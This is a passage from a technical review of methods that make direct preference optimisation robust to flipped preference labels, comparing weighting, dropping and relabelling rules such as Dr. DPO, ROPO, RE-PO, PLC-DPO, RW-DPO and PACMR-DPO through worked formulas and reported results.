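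### Preparing for the worst case

A developer may have no good estimate of the flip rate but some idea of how doubtful each label is. Kim, Verma and colleagues (2025), in *Lightweight Robust Direct Preference Optimization*, propose a method for this situation called DPO-PRO. It starts from a soft score for each pair, which is an estimate q of the share of people who prefer A. The score may come from several annotators' votes, repeated answers from a model acting as judge, or a reward model. DPO-PRO assumes that the true share p is close to this estimate:

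(p − q)² ≤ ρ × q × (1 − q)

The setting ρ (rho) controls how far p may be from q. At each step, training uses the value of p within this range that gives the current model the highest loss. If the model favours A, that is the lowest allowed share for A:

worst-case share = q − √(ρ × q × (1 − q))

This adds a penalty to the DPO loss equal to the square root times the size of the margin, until the worst-case share reaches 0 or 1. The penalty is largest when opinion is evenly split and zero when it is unanimous, so the model can learn a large margin only where the scores show clear agreement.

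Like cDPO, the method makes the model more cautious and isn't designed to recover the clean preference. With q at 0.74 and ρ at 0.1, the worst-case share is 0.60 and the best margin is 0.41, well below both 1.05 and 2.20. When the split is closer than about 65 to 35, the best margin is zero and the model learns no preference.

With an ordinary single label, q is 1 or 0, so the penalty disappears and DPO-PRO is the same as plain DPO. Kim and colleagues suggest replacing 1 with a slightly lower number, but then every pair gets the same penalty coefficient, however doubtful its label is.

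To test DPO-PRO, the DPO-PRO paper scored the pairs in UltraFeedback with a reward model and mixed each score with its opposite to simulate flips. The win rates below are against the dataset's chosen responses, with the same reward model as judge.

| Method | No flips | 30% flips | 60% flips |
|---|---|---|---|
| DPO | 29.8% | 28.2% | 21.8% |
| Dr. DPO | 29.4% | 29.1% | 21.4% |
| DPO-PRO, ρ = 0.008 | 32.6% | 27.8% | 22.0% |
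| DPO-PRO, ρ = 0.1 | 27.2% | 27.0% | 24.1% |

Kim and colleagues write that DPO-PRO does better than the other methods at every noise level on this measure, but at 30% flips it did worse than both rivals. Both versions in the table beat both rivals only at 60%, where the scores favour the worse response. At that rate, a true share of 90% becomes 42%. Plain DPO would then learn a margin of −0.32, and DPO-PRO with ρ at 0.1 a margin of zero. Learning less helps when the labels are mostly wrong, but that doesn't show that the method can find the right preference in moderately noisy data.

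A second test is hard to interpret. A language model wrote scoring rules to decide which participants in a maternal health programme should receive phone calls. With 30% of preferences flipped, DPO-PRO won 63.9% of comparisons and DPO 45.0%. Without flips, DPO-PRO won 35.3% and DPO 55.0%. Flips should not make a method better, so the rise in DPO-PRO's win rate suggests that something other than robustness to noise affected the results.

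### One label per pair and one rate for all pairs

The best margins above apply when many people label each pair. With only one label per pair, as in most datasets, no positive weight makes the best margin finite, and neither does rDPO or UDPO. With cDPO, the best margin is 1.39 at a flip rate of 20%, but it is the same for weak and strong preferences.

A single label also reveals little about whether it is flipped. Luo and colleagues calculate the lowest possible error rate for someone who knows the true margin and initially considers a flip as likely as not:

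lowest error rate = 1 / (1 + e^|true margin|)

This is 27% at a margin of 1 and 10% at a margin of 2.20.

The missing information has to come from other pairs. Suppose a dataset contains 100 questions about capital cities, each with one correct answer, one wrong answer and one label, and 20 of the labels are wrong. If a model learns a general preference for correct answers, the 100 pairs are in effect one kind of pair with labels split 80 to 20, and the corrections apply to that split. If the model memorises each label instead, each pair is a separate case with a unanimous label, and the model learns the 20 errors too.

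Qu and colleagues' proof assumes that the model can set the margin of each pair independently, which makes it possible to analyse one pair at a time. But a model with that much freedom can also memorise every label, so the corrections work on real data only to the extent that this assumption fails and the model must treat similar pairs alike.

When pairs share information, differences in their flip rates also matter. Suppose the average rate is 20%, but it is 5% for factual questions and 40% for questions of style, and 90% of people prefer A in both cases. Labels for A then make up 86% of the total on factual questions and 58% on questions of style. With an assumed rate of 20%, rDPO and UDPO have no finite best margin for factual questions and a best margin of only 0.55 for questions of style. Luo and colleagues criticise corrections based on one flip rate because they treat every comparison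 alike and so cannot identify which labels are wrong. UDPO responds to the model's own margins, but it still starts with the same assumed flip rate for factual questions as for questions of style.

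## Weights set by whether the model agrees with the label

A single flip rate can't show which labels are wrong. For that, a developer needs evidence about individual pairs, and the cheapest source is the model in training. Once it has learned from mostly correct labels that correct answers win, a pair that marks Sydney as chosen gets a negative margin. If that margin is an accurate estimate of the true preference and labels flip at rate η, Bayes' theorem turns it into a verdict on the label:

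log-odds that the label is unflipped = m + log((1 − η) / η)

At a flip rate of 20%, a label with a margin of +1 has a 92% chance of being unflipped, and one with a margin of −3 has a 17% chance.

Most methods in this section convert the margin into a weight, but they treat doubtful pairs differently. The same two pairs, with margins of +1 and −3, serve as a test for each rule. Plain DPO pushes the model towards their labels with strengths of 0.269 and 0.953, so the pair at −3, whose label the model disagrees with, has 3.5 times the influence of the other.

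### Weakening the pull of contradicted pairs

Wu, Xie and colleagues (2024), in *Towards Robust Alignment of Language Models*, change DPO by one line of code. Their method, Dr. DPO, replaces the average loss with

Dr. DPO loss = −β′ × log(average of σ(m)^(1/β′))

The setting β′ is separate from DPO's β. The gradient of this loss is DPO's gradient with each pair multiplied by

weight = σ(m)^(1/β′) / average of σ(m)^(1/β′)

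At the default β′ of 1, the weight is proportional to the probability that the model gives the label, which is 0.731 for the first pair and 0.047 for the second. In a batch of only these two pairs, dividing by the average of 0.389 gives weights of 1.88 and 0.12, and the pulls become 0.505 and 0.116. The second pair, whose label the model disagrees with, now has less than a quarter of the first pair's influence.

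Later papers disagree about whether Dr. DPO is a uniform or a per-pair correction. Luo and colleagues list it among the global methods, which "treat every comparison alike". Cho and colleagues group it with uniform corrections in their introduction, but a page later they describe it as a way to control the reliability of individual pairs. Its gradient can give one pair fifteen times the weight of another, so it is a per-pair correction, though it has only one global setting. It stores no reliability for any pair, and its weights are relative within a batch, so if every pair in a batch had a margin of −3, each would keep a weight of 1.

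The name Dr. DPO is also misleading. "Dr." stands for distributionally robustifying, and Wu and colleagues present the loss as training against the worst case. Worst-case training normally gives extra weight to the pairs with the highest loss, as DPO-PRO does when it uses the least favourable share within a range, and this would increase the influence of flipped labels. The Dr. DPO formula instead uses the weights that make the observed labels most probable, with a penalty for departing from equal weights. This optimistic choice of weights makes the loss resistant to flipped labels.

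The setting β′ determines which pairs have the most influence. A pair's influence, including its weight, is strongest at a margin of −log β′, which is 0 at the default β′ of 1, 0.69 at 0.5 and −0.69 at 2. A very small β′ discards even pairs whose labels the model only slightly disagrees with. In an example from Wu and colleagues with β′ at 0.1, the two pairs have margins equivalent to 2.25 and −0.54, and weights of about 2 and 0.

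A rule that favours labels the model already agrees with also exaggerates preferences. Suppose again that many people label the same two responses, and that a share q of the labels favours A. The weight of a label for A divided by that of a label for B is e^(u/β′), where u is the model's current margin for A. Putting this ratio into the formula that Qu and colleagues derived gives

best u = log(q / (1 − q)) + u / β′

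For β′ above 1, the solution is DPO's best margin multiplied by β′/(β′ − 1). In the running example, where 90% of people prefer A but flips leave only 74% of labels in its favour, a β′ of 2 doubles the margin from 1.05 to 2.09, close to the correct 2.20. The close match is a coincidence, since the same doubling applies to clean labels. At the default β′ of 1 there is no finite solution, and any majority, even 51 to 49, pushes the margin up without limit. Below 1, the model can even end up favouring the minority's choice if its margin starts far enough on that side.

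*ROPO* starts from the opposite end, with a pull that its developers consider sensible, and works back to a loss. Its gradient coefficient is

pull = 4α / (1 + α)² × σ(−m) × (1 + α × σ(m))

The first factor keeps the maximum at 1. With α at 14, the value used in the main experiments, the pull is 0.752 at a margin of +1, peaks just below zero, and falls to 0.394 at −3. It never vanishes. However strongly the model contradicts a label, the pull stays above 0.249. The corresponding loss is a mixture of two parts:

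ROPO loss = 0.25 × DPO loss + 3.48 × σ(−m)

The second part is σ(−m), the probability that the model gives to the opposite label. Minimising its average is equivalent to maximising the average of σ(m), as Dr. DPO does at a β′ of 1, so on its own this part would train the model in the same direction and have the same weakness. *ROPO* proves that, at any flip rate below one half, this part is minimised when the model is completely certain of the majority's choice, and it keeps some DPO loss partly to avoid discrimination against minorities. The DPO part is too small to have much effect. When 60% of labels favour one response, the best margin is 2.04 for the mixture, which corresponds to a probability of 88% for that response, and 0.41 for plain DPO, which corresponds to 60%.

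Hölder-DPO (Fujisawa and colleagues, 2025) also uses the shape of the loss to reduce the influence of pairs that the model strongly contradicts. Cao, Xu and colleagues (2025), in *RE-PO*, call this shape "redescending", meaning that a pair's influence first grows as the model contradicts it, then falls to zero in extreme cases. Dr. DPO has the same property at its default setting. ROPO has it only in part, because of the floor of 0.249.

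### Dropping a fixed share of the pairs

Besides damping, ROPO gives each pair a weight between 0 and 1 and requires the weights to add up to a fixed total, such as 80% of the number of pairs. Training minimises the weighted loss over both the model and the weights. With the model held fixed, the weighted loss is smallest when the pairs with the lowest losses get a weight of 1 and the others get 0. ROPO alternates between training the model on the retained pairs and updating the weights to drop the pairs with the highest losses.

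Both parts of the ROPO loss fall as the margin rises, so ROPO drops the pairs with the lowest margins. For the same model, ranking the pairs by DPO loss would give the same order. If ROPO filters better than DPO, as the ROPO paper reports, training with its loss must produce more informative margins.

With a budget, ROPO drops a fixed share of the pairs, starting with the lowest margins, so whether it drops a pair depends on the pair's rank. At 20%, it keeps the pair at −3 if 30% of the dataset has a lower margin, and it can drop the pair at +1 if the model agrees with most labels more strongly. It also drops a fifth of the pairs when the dataset is clean. *ROPO* recommends 20% for general use and acknowledges that a preset share may remove too many pairs or too few.

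Dropping a pair also loses its prompt, which may be important. For instance, one wrong label could remove a prompt written to reduce occupational discrimination. ROPO therefore has the model write several new responses to each dropped prompt. It pairs every new response with each of the two original ones, marks the original as chosen, and adds the pair with the lowest loss to the dataset.

This repair assumes that both original responses are better than anything the model writes. That may hold early in training with a good dataset, but one of the originals is the worse response of the pair, labelled as rejected or, if the label was flipped, as chosen. Picking the candidate with the lowest loss reduces the risk that the assumption is wrong only as far as the model can judge its own responses. It also favours comparisons that the model already gets right, so the model learns little from them.

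### Splitting a pair between its label and the reverse

RE-PO, the method of Cao and colleagues, keeps every pair and divides it between the two possible labels. It assumes that annotator k gives the correct label with probability η_k, a number between 0 and 1 called the annotator's reliability. (In the last section, η was a flip rate, so η_k is its opposite.) The weight is the probability that the label is correct, given the reliability and the model's current opinion:

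weight = η_k × σ(m) / [η_k × σ(m) + (1 − η_k) × σ(−m)]

RE-PO loss = −weight × log σ(m) − (1 − weight) × log σ(−m)

This is expectation-maximisation, a standard algorithm for problems in which some of the data is hidden, in this case whether each label is correct. One step estimates whether each label is correct, with the model and the reliabilities held fixed. The other step updates the model on the weighted loss and sets each annotator's reliability to the average weight of that annotator's labels. In practice, RE-PO works through small batches and moves each reliability only part of the way towards the batch average.

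If an annotator with a reliability of 0.8 labelled both test pairs, the weights are 0.92 and 0.17, which average 0.54. Moving the reliability a tenth of the way to that average lowers it to 0.77, which slightly lowers the weight of every other pair the annotator labelled. The main thing RE-PO adds to a rule based on margins is that a pair can lose weight because its annotator made mistakes on other pairs.

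The pull of a pair works out as its weight minus σ(m), which leads to a surprising result.

| Annotator's reliability | Weight at a margin of −3 | Pull at +1 | Pull at −3 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.95 | 0.49 | 0.250 | 0.439 |
| 0.8 | 0.17 | 0.185 | 0.119 |
| 0.6 | 0.07 | 0.072 | 0.022 |
| 0.5 | 0.05 | 0 | 0 |
| 0.3 | 0.02 | −0.193 | −0.027 |

The table shows that if an annotator is right more than half the time, each of their labels still pulls the model towards the original preference. Cao and colleagues write instead that for a noisy label the reversed part dominates the loss and turns the training towards the true preference. At a reliability of 0.8 and a margin of −3, the reversed label gets 83% of the weight, but the pair still pulls towards its original label with a strength of 0.119. The model already agrees with the reversed label, so the reversed part reduces the pull by only about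 0.04. The training turns towards the reversed label only when an annotator's reliability is below one half, and then it does so for all of that person's labels.

UDPO at a flip rate of 20% also has a pull of exactly 0.119. With one annotator, RE-PO and UDPO follow the same gradient, except that RE-PO estimates the flip rate during training. If a dataset doesn't record who gave each label, all its pairs have to share one reliability, and RE-PO's only advantage over a global correction is that it estimates the rate. RE-PO can also be applied to other preference losses by replacing the margin in the weight formula with the loss for the reversed label minus the loss for the label as given. For DPO, this difference equals the margin.

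PLC-DPO, by Cho and colleagues, divides a pair three ways, because an arbitrary label on a tie shouldn't push the model in either direction. It first standardises the margin by subtracting a running mean and dividing by a running standard deviation:

z = (m − mean margin) / standard deviation of the margins

Three scores then compete for the pair:

clean score = z / 0.55

flip score = −z / 0.55

tie score = −|z| / 1.15

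Each score also has a constant that expresses an initial preference for that state. Cho and colleagues don't list these constants among their settings, so the example below makes them equal. The divisors come from the "aggressive" preset that they use for their main results. Raising e to each score and dividing each result by the sum of all three gives the shares used to weight three losses: the DPO loss, the DPO loss with the label reversed, and a tie loss of log(1 + e^|m|). The tie loss is lowest at a margin of zero, so it pulls other margins towards zero.

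Two safeguards limit the correction. During a warm-up, the first 7% of training, the model learns from plain DPO alone. After that, the corrected loss replaces part of the DPO loss, and the replaced part depends on how clearly one state wins:

confidence = ((largest share − 1/3) / (2/3))^0.8

final loss = (1 − g) × DPO loss + g × corrected loss, where g rises to 0.85 × confidence

When all three shares are equal, the confidence is zero and the model trains on the pair as in DPO. With a running mean of 0 and a standard deviation of 1, the results for the test pairs are as follows.

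| | Margin +1 | Margin −3 |
|---|---|---|
| Clean share | 0.914 | 0.00002 |
| Flip share | 0.024 | 0.9997 |
| Tie share | 0.062 | 0.0003 |
| Part of the loss replaced (g) | 0.76 | 0.85 |
| Pull towards the label | 0.203 | 0.103 |

The shares are far more extreme than the evidence justifies. At a margin of −3, the flip share is about 55,000 times the clean share, but Bayes' theorem would give odds of only 20 to 1 in favour of a flip if flipped and correct labels were equally common beforehand. Cho and colleagues warn that the shares are signals for choosing a training action, not calibrated probabilities.

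Even so, the contradicted pair still pulls the model towards its label. The original label, with 15% of the DPO loss, supplies a pull of 0.143, while the reversed label, with 85%, supplies only 0.040 in the other direction. At full strength, the net pull turns against the label only when the raw margin is above −1.73. Reversal therefore needs a margin that is very low compared with others in the dataset but close to zero. The experiments of Cho and colleagues meet that condition more easily than this example does, because their β was 0.01. At that β, the same changes in the model's probabilities would produce a raw margin of −0.3 instead of −3. The standardised margin would be unchanged, but the net pull would be −0.275, which is against the label.

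With equal constants, the tie state can never have the largest share, because the clean or the flip score is always at least as high. At a standardised margin of zero, where a tie is most plausible, all three shares are one third and the confidence gate switches the correction off. The effect of the tie loss on a typical tie therefore depends heavily on the unlisted constants.

### Full weight unless the contradiction is strong

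PLC-DPO puts some weight on the reversed label for every pair, including those the model agrees with. RW-DPO, by Luo and colleagues, avoids this. It gives each pair its own reliability w and uses the exact probability of the label:

P(label) = w × σ(m) + (1 − w) × σ(−m)

This is UDPO's formula with a separate reliability w for each pair in place of one flip rate. The extra freedom is risky because, if training set each w to make its label most probable, w would be 1 for every positive margin and 0 for every negative one. Training would then reverse every label the model disagreed with, even slightly.

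RW-DPO therefore charges for every departure from full reliability. With u = −log w, which is 0 when w is 1, the charge is

penalty = λu − u² / (2a) for u up to aλ, and aλ² / 2 beyond that

The penalty's slope at u = 0 is λ, so a small disagreement isn't enough to lower w, which stays at exactly 1. The penalty levels off at larger u, so it remains finite even for a full reversal, where w is 0. Luo and colleagues set λ and a through two numbers that are more intuitive. The cut c is the size of contradiction at which a pair starts to lose weight, with λ = e^c − 1. The saturation weight, e^(−aλ), is the reliability at which the penalty stops rising.

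The update itself is a short formula. It uses a margin z that Luo and colleagues divide by a robust standard deviation, which they compute from medians so that a few extreme pairs can't distort it. If z is zero or more, w is 1. Otherwise

new w = the smaller of 1 and [k / (1 + k)] × σ(−z) / (1 − 2σ(z))

k = λ + log(current w) / a, or 0 if that is negative

On the language model, the cut was 0.85 and the saturation weight 0.005. That makes λ about 1.34, and k has the same value on the first pass, when every w is still 1. The pair at +1 keeps its full weight. For a pair three robust deviations below zero, the formula gives 0.573 × 1.052, or about 0.60. If its margin stays the same, later passes lower w only to 0.57.

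A reliability of 0.60 sounds like a mild discount, but on this scale a label loses all its influence at 0.5. The pull of a pair is

pull = (2w − 1) × σ(m) × σ(−m) / P(label)

With a raw margin of −3 and a w of 0.60, the pull is 0.023, compared with 0.953 in plain DPO, so the pair has practically dropped out. It can't go further than that, because with these settings w never falls below 0.54, however strongly the model disagrees with the label.

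Other settings allow reversal. With a cut of 1 and a saturation weight of 0.3, repeated updates take the same pair to 0.67, 0.56, 0.50, 0.44, 0.37, 0.24 and then 0. Each fall in w reduces the penalty for the next one, and once w is below the saturation weight the next step has no penalty. Luo and colleagues suggest such settings when errors are likely to be obvious and the aim is to correct labels. For ambiguous preferences, they recommend settings that only discount.

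R3M, a 2024 method by Bukharin and colleagues, has a similar structure. As Luo and colleagues describe it, R3M adds a separate shift to the margin of each pair and penalises the shift in proportion to its size. If the penalty is 0.3 per unit, the optimal shift raises the margin until the pull has fallen to 0.3. The pair at −3 receives a shift of 3.85, which reduces its pull to 0.3, and the pair at +1, whose pull is already 0.269, needs no shift. R3M in effect caps the pull at 0.3. Luo and colleagues object that a constant penalty rate biases the result, and the cap shows why, since a flipped pair can keep a pull of 0.3 however strong the evidence against its label. RW-DPO's penalty flattens out to avoid this.

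### Testing how firmly the model holds a preference

Because flipped pairs and difficult ones can have the same margin, Cho, Kim and Kim (2026), in *Learning Where It Matters*, look for further evidence in the model's parameters. For each batch, their method, GAPO, finds the small change to the parameters that would lower the batch's average margin fastest. It then measures how far each pair's margin drops under that change, a quantity called the anchor gap, and gives the pair the weight

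weight = β × σ(γ − β × anchor gap)

where γ is a fixed target. If γ is 1, a pair whose gap times β is 3 gets a sixth of the weight of a pair with no gap. GAPO only discounts pairs and never reverses them. Its margins are also different from DPO's, as they compare average log-probabilities per word fragment and need no reference model. The +1 and −3 of the test pairs therefore aren't enough to calculate its weights.

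GAPO gives less weight to preferences that collapse under a slight disturbance, on the assumption that they are less trustworthy. But the formula doesn't guarantee that flipped pairs will have large gaps. For a small disturbance, the gap is large when a pair's gradient is strong and points the same way as the batch average. The gradient of a flipped pair that contradicts the general pattern may point the other way, in which case the disturbance raises the pair's margin and GAPO gives it more weight. The claim that GAPO discounts flipped pairs therefore needs experimental evidence.

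### The two pairs side by side

The next table lists the pulls for the rules for which they can be calculated. It covers margins of +1 and −3, where β is 0.1, and margins of +0.1 and −0.3, which the same changes in probability produce when β is 0.01. The calculations assume a β′ of 1 and a batch of just the two pairs for Dr. DPO, a reliability of 0.8 for RE-PO, and one completed pass with a cut of 0.85 for RW-DPO. The standard deviation of the margins is 1 in the first case and 0.1 in the second.

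| Method | Pull at +1 | Pull at −3 | Pull at +0.1 | Pull at −0.3 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| DPO | 0.269 | 0.953 | 0.475 | 0.574 |
| Dr. DPO | 0.505 | 0.116 | 0.525 | 0.514 |
| ROPO, if it keeps both pairs | 0.752 | 0.394 | 0.987 | 0.995 |
| RE-PO | 0.185 | 0.119 | 0.291 | 0.322 |
| PLC-DPO | 0.203 | 0.103 | 0.409 | −0.275 |
| RW-DPO | 0.269 | 0.023 | 0.475 | 0.103 |

With large margins, every method except plain DPO gives less influence to the pair whose label the model disagrees with. With small margins, Dr. DPO, RE-PO and ROPO's loss hardly distinguish between the two pairs. ROPO's ranking step still does, because it depends only on the order of the margins. PLC-DPO and RW-DPO standardise the margins, so they downweight the pair at −0.3 as much as the pair at −3.

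The methods also differ in which treatments they can apply at all.

| Method | Discounts | Drops | Reverses |
|---|---|---|---|
| Dr. DPO | Yes, relative to the rest of the batch | Only in the limit | No |
| ROPO | Yes, through the loss | Yes, a fixed share | No |
| RE-PO | Yes | Yes, at an annotator reliability of one half | Only for annotators who are usually wrong |
| PLC-DPO | Yes | Partly, through the tie loss | Yes, if the raw margin is small |
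| RW-DPO | Yes | Yes, at a w of one half | Yes, if the settings allow it |
| GAPO | Yes | No | No |
| R3M | Yes, by capping the pull | No | No |
| Hölder-DPO | Yes | Yes, for extreme contradictions | No |

These methods reverse labels less often than their descriptions suggest. Reversal has its main effect near a margin of zero, where the risk of reversing a correct label is also highest. PLC-DPO can reverse labels when margins are small, whereas RW-DPO, as configured for the language model, does not.

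### What the weights need from training

None of these rules can work on an untrained model. Every margin is zero at the start, so Dr. DPO gives each pair a weight of 1, RE-PO weights each label by its annotator's reliability, and ROPO has no differences by which to rank the pairs. PLC-DPO applies its rule only after a warm-up, and RW-DPO starts from a model already trained with plain DPO. Luo and colleagues found that their weights identified flipped pairs more precisely after a second pass through the data than after the first.

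Waiting too long is also a mistake, because every rule here except GAPO's treats a flipped pair as clean once the model has memorised it. The useful period is after the model has learned the general pattern and before it memorises the exceptions. Its length depends on the model, the learning rate and the number of passes over the data.

The initial training also affects which preferences the weights reinforce. Luo and colleagues point out that a model with all its preferences reversed would fit the data just as well if every label counted as flipped, so their method relies on the DPO start and the penalty to avoid that solution. If label errors follow some feature of the responses, even a minority of them can teach the first model a wrong preference, and RW-DPO will then stay close to that model. For example, if the model has learned to prefer long responses, labels that favour short ones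 will get lower weights. Training with those weights strengthens the preference for length, which lowers the weights further in the next round.

Apart from the choice of β, another reason to standardise the margins is that they grow during training, and grow faster once the contradicted pairs have lost their influence. A method with a fixed threshold on the raw margin would therefore flag more and more pairs as training went on, without any new evidence against them.

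The weights also depend on how a method standardises the margins. PLC-DPO subtracts the mean margin, and RW-DPO deliberately doesn't. If training has gone well and the margins have a mean of 1 and a standard deviation of 1, a pair with a margin of +0.5 has a standardised margin of −0.5 in PLC-DPO. With equal constants, its flip share is 70%, although the model agrees with the label. In RW-DPO the same pair stays positive and keeps a reliability of exactly 1. Subtracting the mean makes sense if something other than preference shifts all the margins together, but on clean data it makes below-average agreement look like disagreement.

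Finally, the model must not be able to lower its loss by changing the weights. Suppose each pair's DPO loss were multiplied by σ(m) and training could adjust both factors. At a margin of −3, the product is 0.145. Moving the margin towards the label, to −2, would raise the product to 0.254, while moving it away, to −4, would halve it to 0.072. Training would push the model to contradict the label more strongly, because this would lower the pair's weight. PLC-DPO prevents this by treating the shares as constants when it computes the gradient. RE-PO and RW-DPO hold their weights fixed while they update the model. Dr. DPO doesn't need this precaution, because its weights appear only in the gradient of its loss, and that loss always falls as a margin rises.

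## Weights learned from other evidence

A rule based on the margin uses only evidence from the model being trained, so it tends to reinforce what that model has already learned. Other methods add evidence from elsewhere, such as a few dozen labels known to be correct, a reworded prompt, the length of the responses or the probabilities of single tokens (word fragments). Some of this evidence is less independent of the margin than it seems.

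### A surrogate model trained on clean pairs

Kong, Xu and colleagues (2024), in *Perplexity-aware Correction for Robust Alignment with Noisy Preferences*, repair the labels before the final training starts. Their method, PerpCorrect, needs about 50 clean pairs. It relies on perplexity, which is e raised to the average negative log-probability per token and is high when a model finds a text surprising. Each pair gets the score

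perplexity difference = log perplexity(prompt + chosen) − log perplexity(prompt + rejected)

A positive difference suggests a flip, because the chosen response is less predictable to the model than the rejected one. Before preference training, the differences cluster around zero for both flipped and correct pairs, so Kong and colleagues train a copy of the model, called the surrogate, with DPO on the clean pairs. The differences then form two overlapping bell curves. Flipping a label only changes the sign of the difference, so the curves are mirror images, with means of −μ for correct labels and +μ for flipped ones.

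PerpCorrect reverses every label whose difference lies beyond the point where the two curves cross. If s is their standard deviation and ε the share of flipped pairs, that point is

threshold = s² / (2μ) × log((1 − ε) / ε)

With μ and s both at 1 and 20% of labels flipped, the threshold is 0.69. Reversing the labels beyond it would correct 62% of the flipped labels and wrongly reverse 4.5% of the correct ones, leaving 11% of labels wrong instead of 20%. To separate the curves further, Kong and colleagues train the surrogate for several more rounds on the pairs with the most extreme differences, after reversing the labels at the end where they suspect flips. Any preference method can then train a new model on the relabelled data.

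The next table gives reward accuracy on test pairs from Golden HH, a set of dialogues, for Llama2-7B.

| Method | 10% flipped | 20% flipped | 30% flipped | 40% flipped |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| DPO | 92.5% | 82.6% | 68.5% | 53.2% |
| rDPO | 96.7% | 95.2% | 93.9% | 90.5% |
| PerpCorrect, then DPO | 97.5% | 96.2% | 95.5% | 94.9% |

rDPO, which uses a single flip rate, achieved most of PerpCorrect's gain over DPO. PerpCorrect beat rDPO by about one point at a flip rate of 20% and by more than four at 40%. The gap was much larger on OASST1, a harder set of conversations, where the smaller model phi-2 reached 68.5% with PerpCorrect at 40% flips, compared with 45.2% for rDPO and 52.4% for DPO.

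With 40% of the Golden HH labels flipped, 10 clean pairs brought the accuracy to 81.4%, 30 to 94.2% and 200 to 96.0%. Such high accuracy from 30 pairs is surprising, and one likely reason for it is that the dataset is easy. Xu, Ye and colleagues (2026) note in *When Human Preferences Flip* that its chosen and rejected responses come from distinct distributions, so the surrogate may only need to learn which source a response came from. PerpCorrect also takes a lot of compute, since the surrogate is as large as the final model and has to score the whole dataset in every round.

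### Choosing weights by their effect on clean pairs

A clean set can also be used to learn the weights directly. *Meta-Weight-Net* (Shu, Xie and colleagues, 2019) introduced this idea for classifiers, using a small neural network that takes the loss of a training example and returns the example's weight. *CMW-Net* (Shu, Yuan and colleagues, 2022) explains that such a network can represent many hand-designed weighting rules, so the clean data can in effect determine which rule is used.

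This is an optimisation problem with two levels. On the inner level, the main model minimises the weighted loss on the noisy data. On the outer level, the weight network minimises the loss that the resulting main model has on the clean data. An exact solution would require training the main model from start to finish for every candidate weight network, so in practice the two take turns. In MWN-DPO, a version for preference pairs that Qu and colleagues built as a comparison, each round has five steps:

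1. The weight network assigns a weight to each pair in a noisy batch.
2. The language model takes a trial step on the weighted loss.
3. The procedure measures the trial model's DPO loss on a batch of clean pairs.
4. It adjusts the weight network in the direction that would have made this clean loss lower.
5. It discards the trial step, computes new weights for the noisy batch and takes the real step.

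The adjustment in step 4 depends on one number for each noisy pair:

c = (gradient of the clean loss) · (gradient of the noisy pair's loss)

The dot means multiplying the gradients entry by entry and adding the results. When c is positive, training on the noisy pair also lowers the clean loss, so the update to the weight network raises that pair's weight. In a model with two parameters and a clean gradient of (2, 1), a noisy pair with a gradient of (1, 1) has a c of 3 and gains weight, while one with a gradient of (−1, 0) has a c of −2 and loses weight. Flipped pairs tend to have a negative c because they push the model away from the preferences in the clean set.

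But the network gives two pairs with the same inputs the same weight, even if only one of them is flipped. This is a serious limit in DPO, where the loss depends only on the margin, so a network that receives only the loss can learn only another rule for weighting pairs by their margin. The clean set determines how steep that rule is and where it cuts off, but adds no evidence about any particular noisy pair.

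Qu and colleagues use two inputs, the margin m and the sum of the two implicit rewards. From these, the network computes two numbers, a and b, and the weight is

weight = σ(a × m + b)

Initially, a is 1 and b is 0, so the weight is σ(m), Dr. DPO's default weight before division by the batch average. Flipping a label reverses the margin but leaves the sum unchanged, so the sum alone isn't enough to detect a flip. The learned weights still rise with the margin almost everywhere, and the sum mainly adjusts the slope and the cut-off. Qu and colleagues prove that two-level training can in principle find the weight ratio that undoes the flips, but their proof lets each pair's weight vary freely.

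Other weight networks take more than the current margin as input. MetaPO (Li, Zhou and Zhao, 2026, *Learning Temporally-Aware Sample Weights for Preference Optimization*) uses the history of a pair: how its margin has developed, how much its learning fluctuates and how far the model has moved from the reference model. This history might separate flipped pairs from difficult ones with the same margin, because the margin of a difficult pair may rise slowly but steadily, while that of a flipped pair may go up and down as training on similar pairs counteracts its updates. Li and colleagues report gains of up to 2.4 points over strong baselines on AlpacaEval 2.0 and Arena-Hard, and attribute over 70% of the weighting decisions to the features that track change over time. *Aligner, Diagnose Thyself* (Li, Zhao and Zhang, 2026) combines three other signals: the consistency of the preference, the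 difficulty of learning it and the model's confidence when it generates the responses.

### Replacing clean labels with consistency

PACMR-DPO, the main method of Qu and colleagues, is for developers who have no clean labels. It keeps the weight network and the five steps but replaces the clean loss in step 3. The researchers reword prompts by translating them from English into Chinese and back, and leave the responses unchanged. A model that has learned a real preference should still prefer the same response after the rewording.

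The trial model first produces a pseudo-label from the original prompt, without using the label in the data. If it gives response A a probability of at least 0.6 of being better, the pseudo-label is A. If the probability is 0.4 or less, the pseudo-label is B, and pairs in between drop out of this step. The outer loss is then

outer loss = −log(probability of the pseudo-label, given the translated prompt)

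If the trial model gives A a probability of 0.70 with the original prompt and 0.62 with the translated one, the loss is 0.48. If the second probability is 0.45, the loss is 0.80.

This loss rewards confidence as well as consistency. A probability of 0.70 on both prompts is as consistent as 0.95 on both, but the loss is 0.36 in the first case and 0.05 in the second. The weight network can therefore lower the outer loss by favouring pairs that strengthen the preferences the model already has.

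Computing c exactly for a large model takes a lot of memory, because the calculation has to run back through the trial step. PACMR-DPO estimates it by moving the parameters a tiny distance along the gradient d of the outer loss, then the same distance the other way, and comparing the pair's loss at the two points:

c ≈ [loss(parameters + h × d) − loss(parameters − h × d)] / (2h)

Qu and colleagues set h to 0.003. If the two losses are 0.694 and 0.690, c is about 0.67. The estimate takes two extra evaluations of the loss and no extra gradients. They save more by updating the weight network only at every tenth step and by using LoRA, which trains a small set of added parameters instead of the whole model. Four graphics cards with 24 gigabytes of memory each were enough for Llama-2-7B.

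The experiments used TL;DR, a set of summaries of Reddit posts, and Anthropic HH, a set of dialogues about helpfulness and harmlessness. GPT-5.1 compared each method's responses to 800 prompts with plain DPO's. It judged every pair in both orders, and contradictory verdicts counted as ties. Ties lower the win rates reported below, so a method can win more often than it loses against DPO and still have a win rate of less than 50%.

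| Method | TL;DR, 20% flipped | TL;DR, 30% | TL;DR, 40% | HH, 20% flipped | HH, 30% | HH, 40% |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| cDPO | 14.1% | 11.1% | 11.0% | 18.6% | 14.4% | 13.1% |
| rDPO | 45.4% | 53.6% | 52.4% | 44.5% | 49.9% | 41.4% |
| Dr. DPO | 55.4% | 60.9% | 49.6% | 60.5% | 60.6% | 39.9% |
| Fixed weight σ(m) | 55.0% | 61.5% | 49.4% | 62.6% | 63.9% | 37.5% |
| MWN-DPO, clean set | 52.8% | 61.9% | 62.6% | 58.9% | 73.4% | 39.0% |
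| PACMR-DPO | 61.6% | 61.1% | 61.1% | 65.1% | 74.0% | 40.6% |

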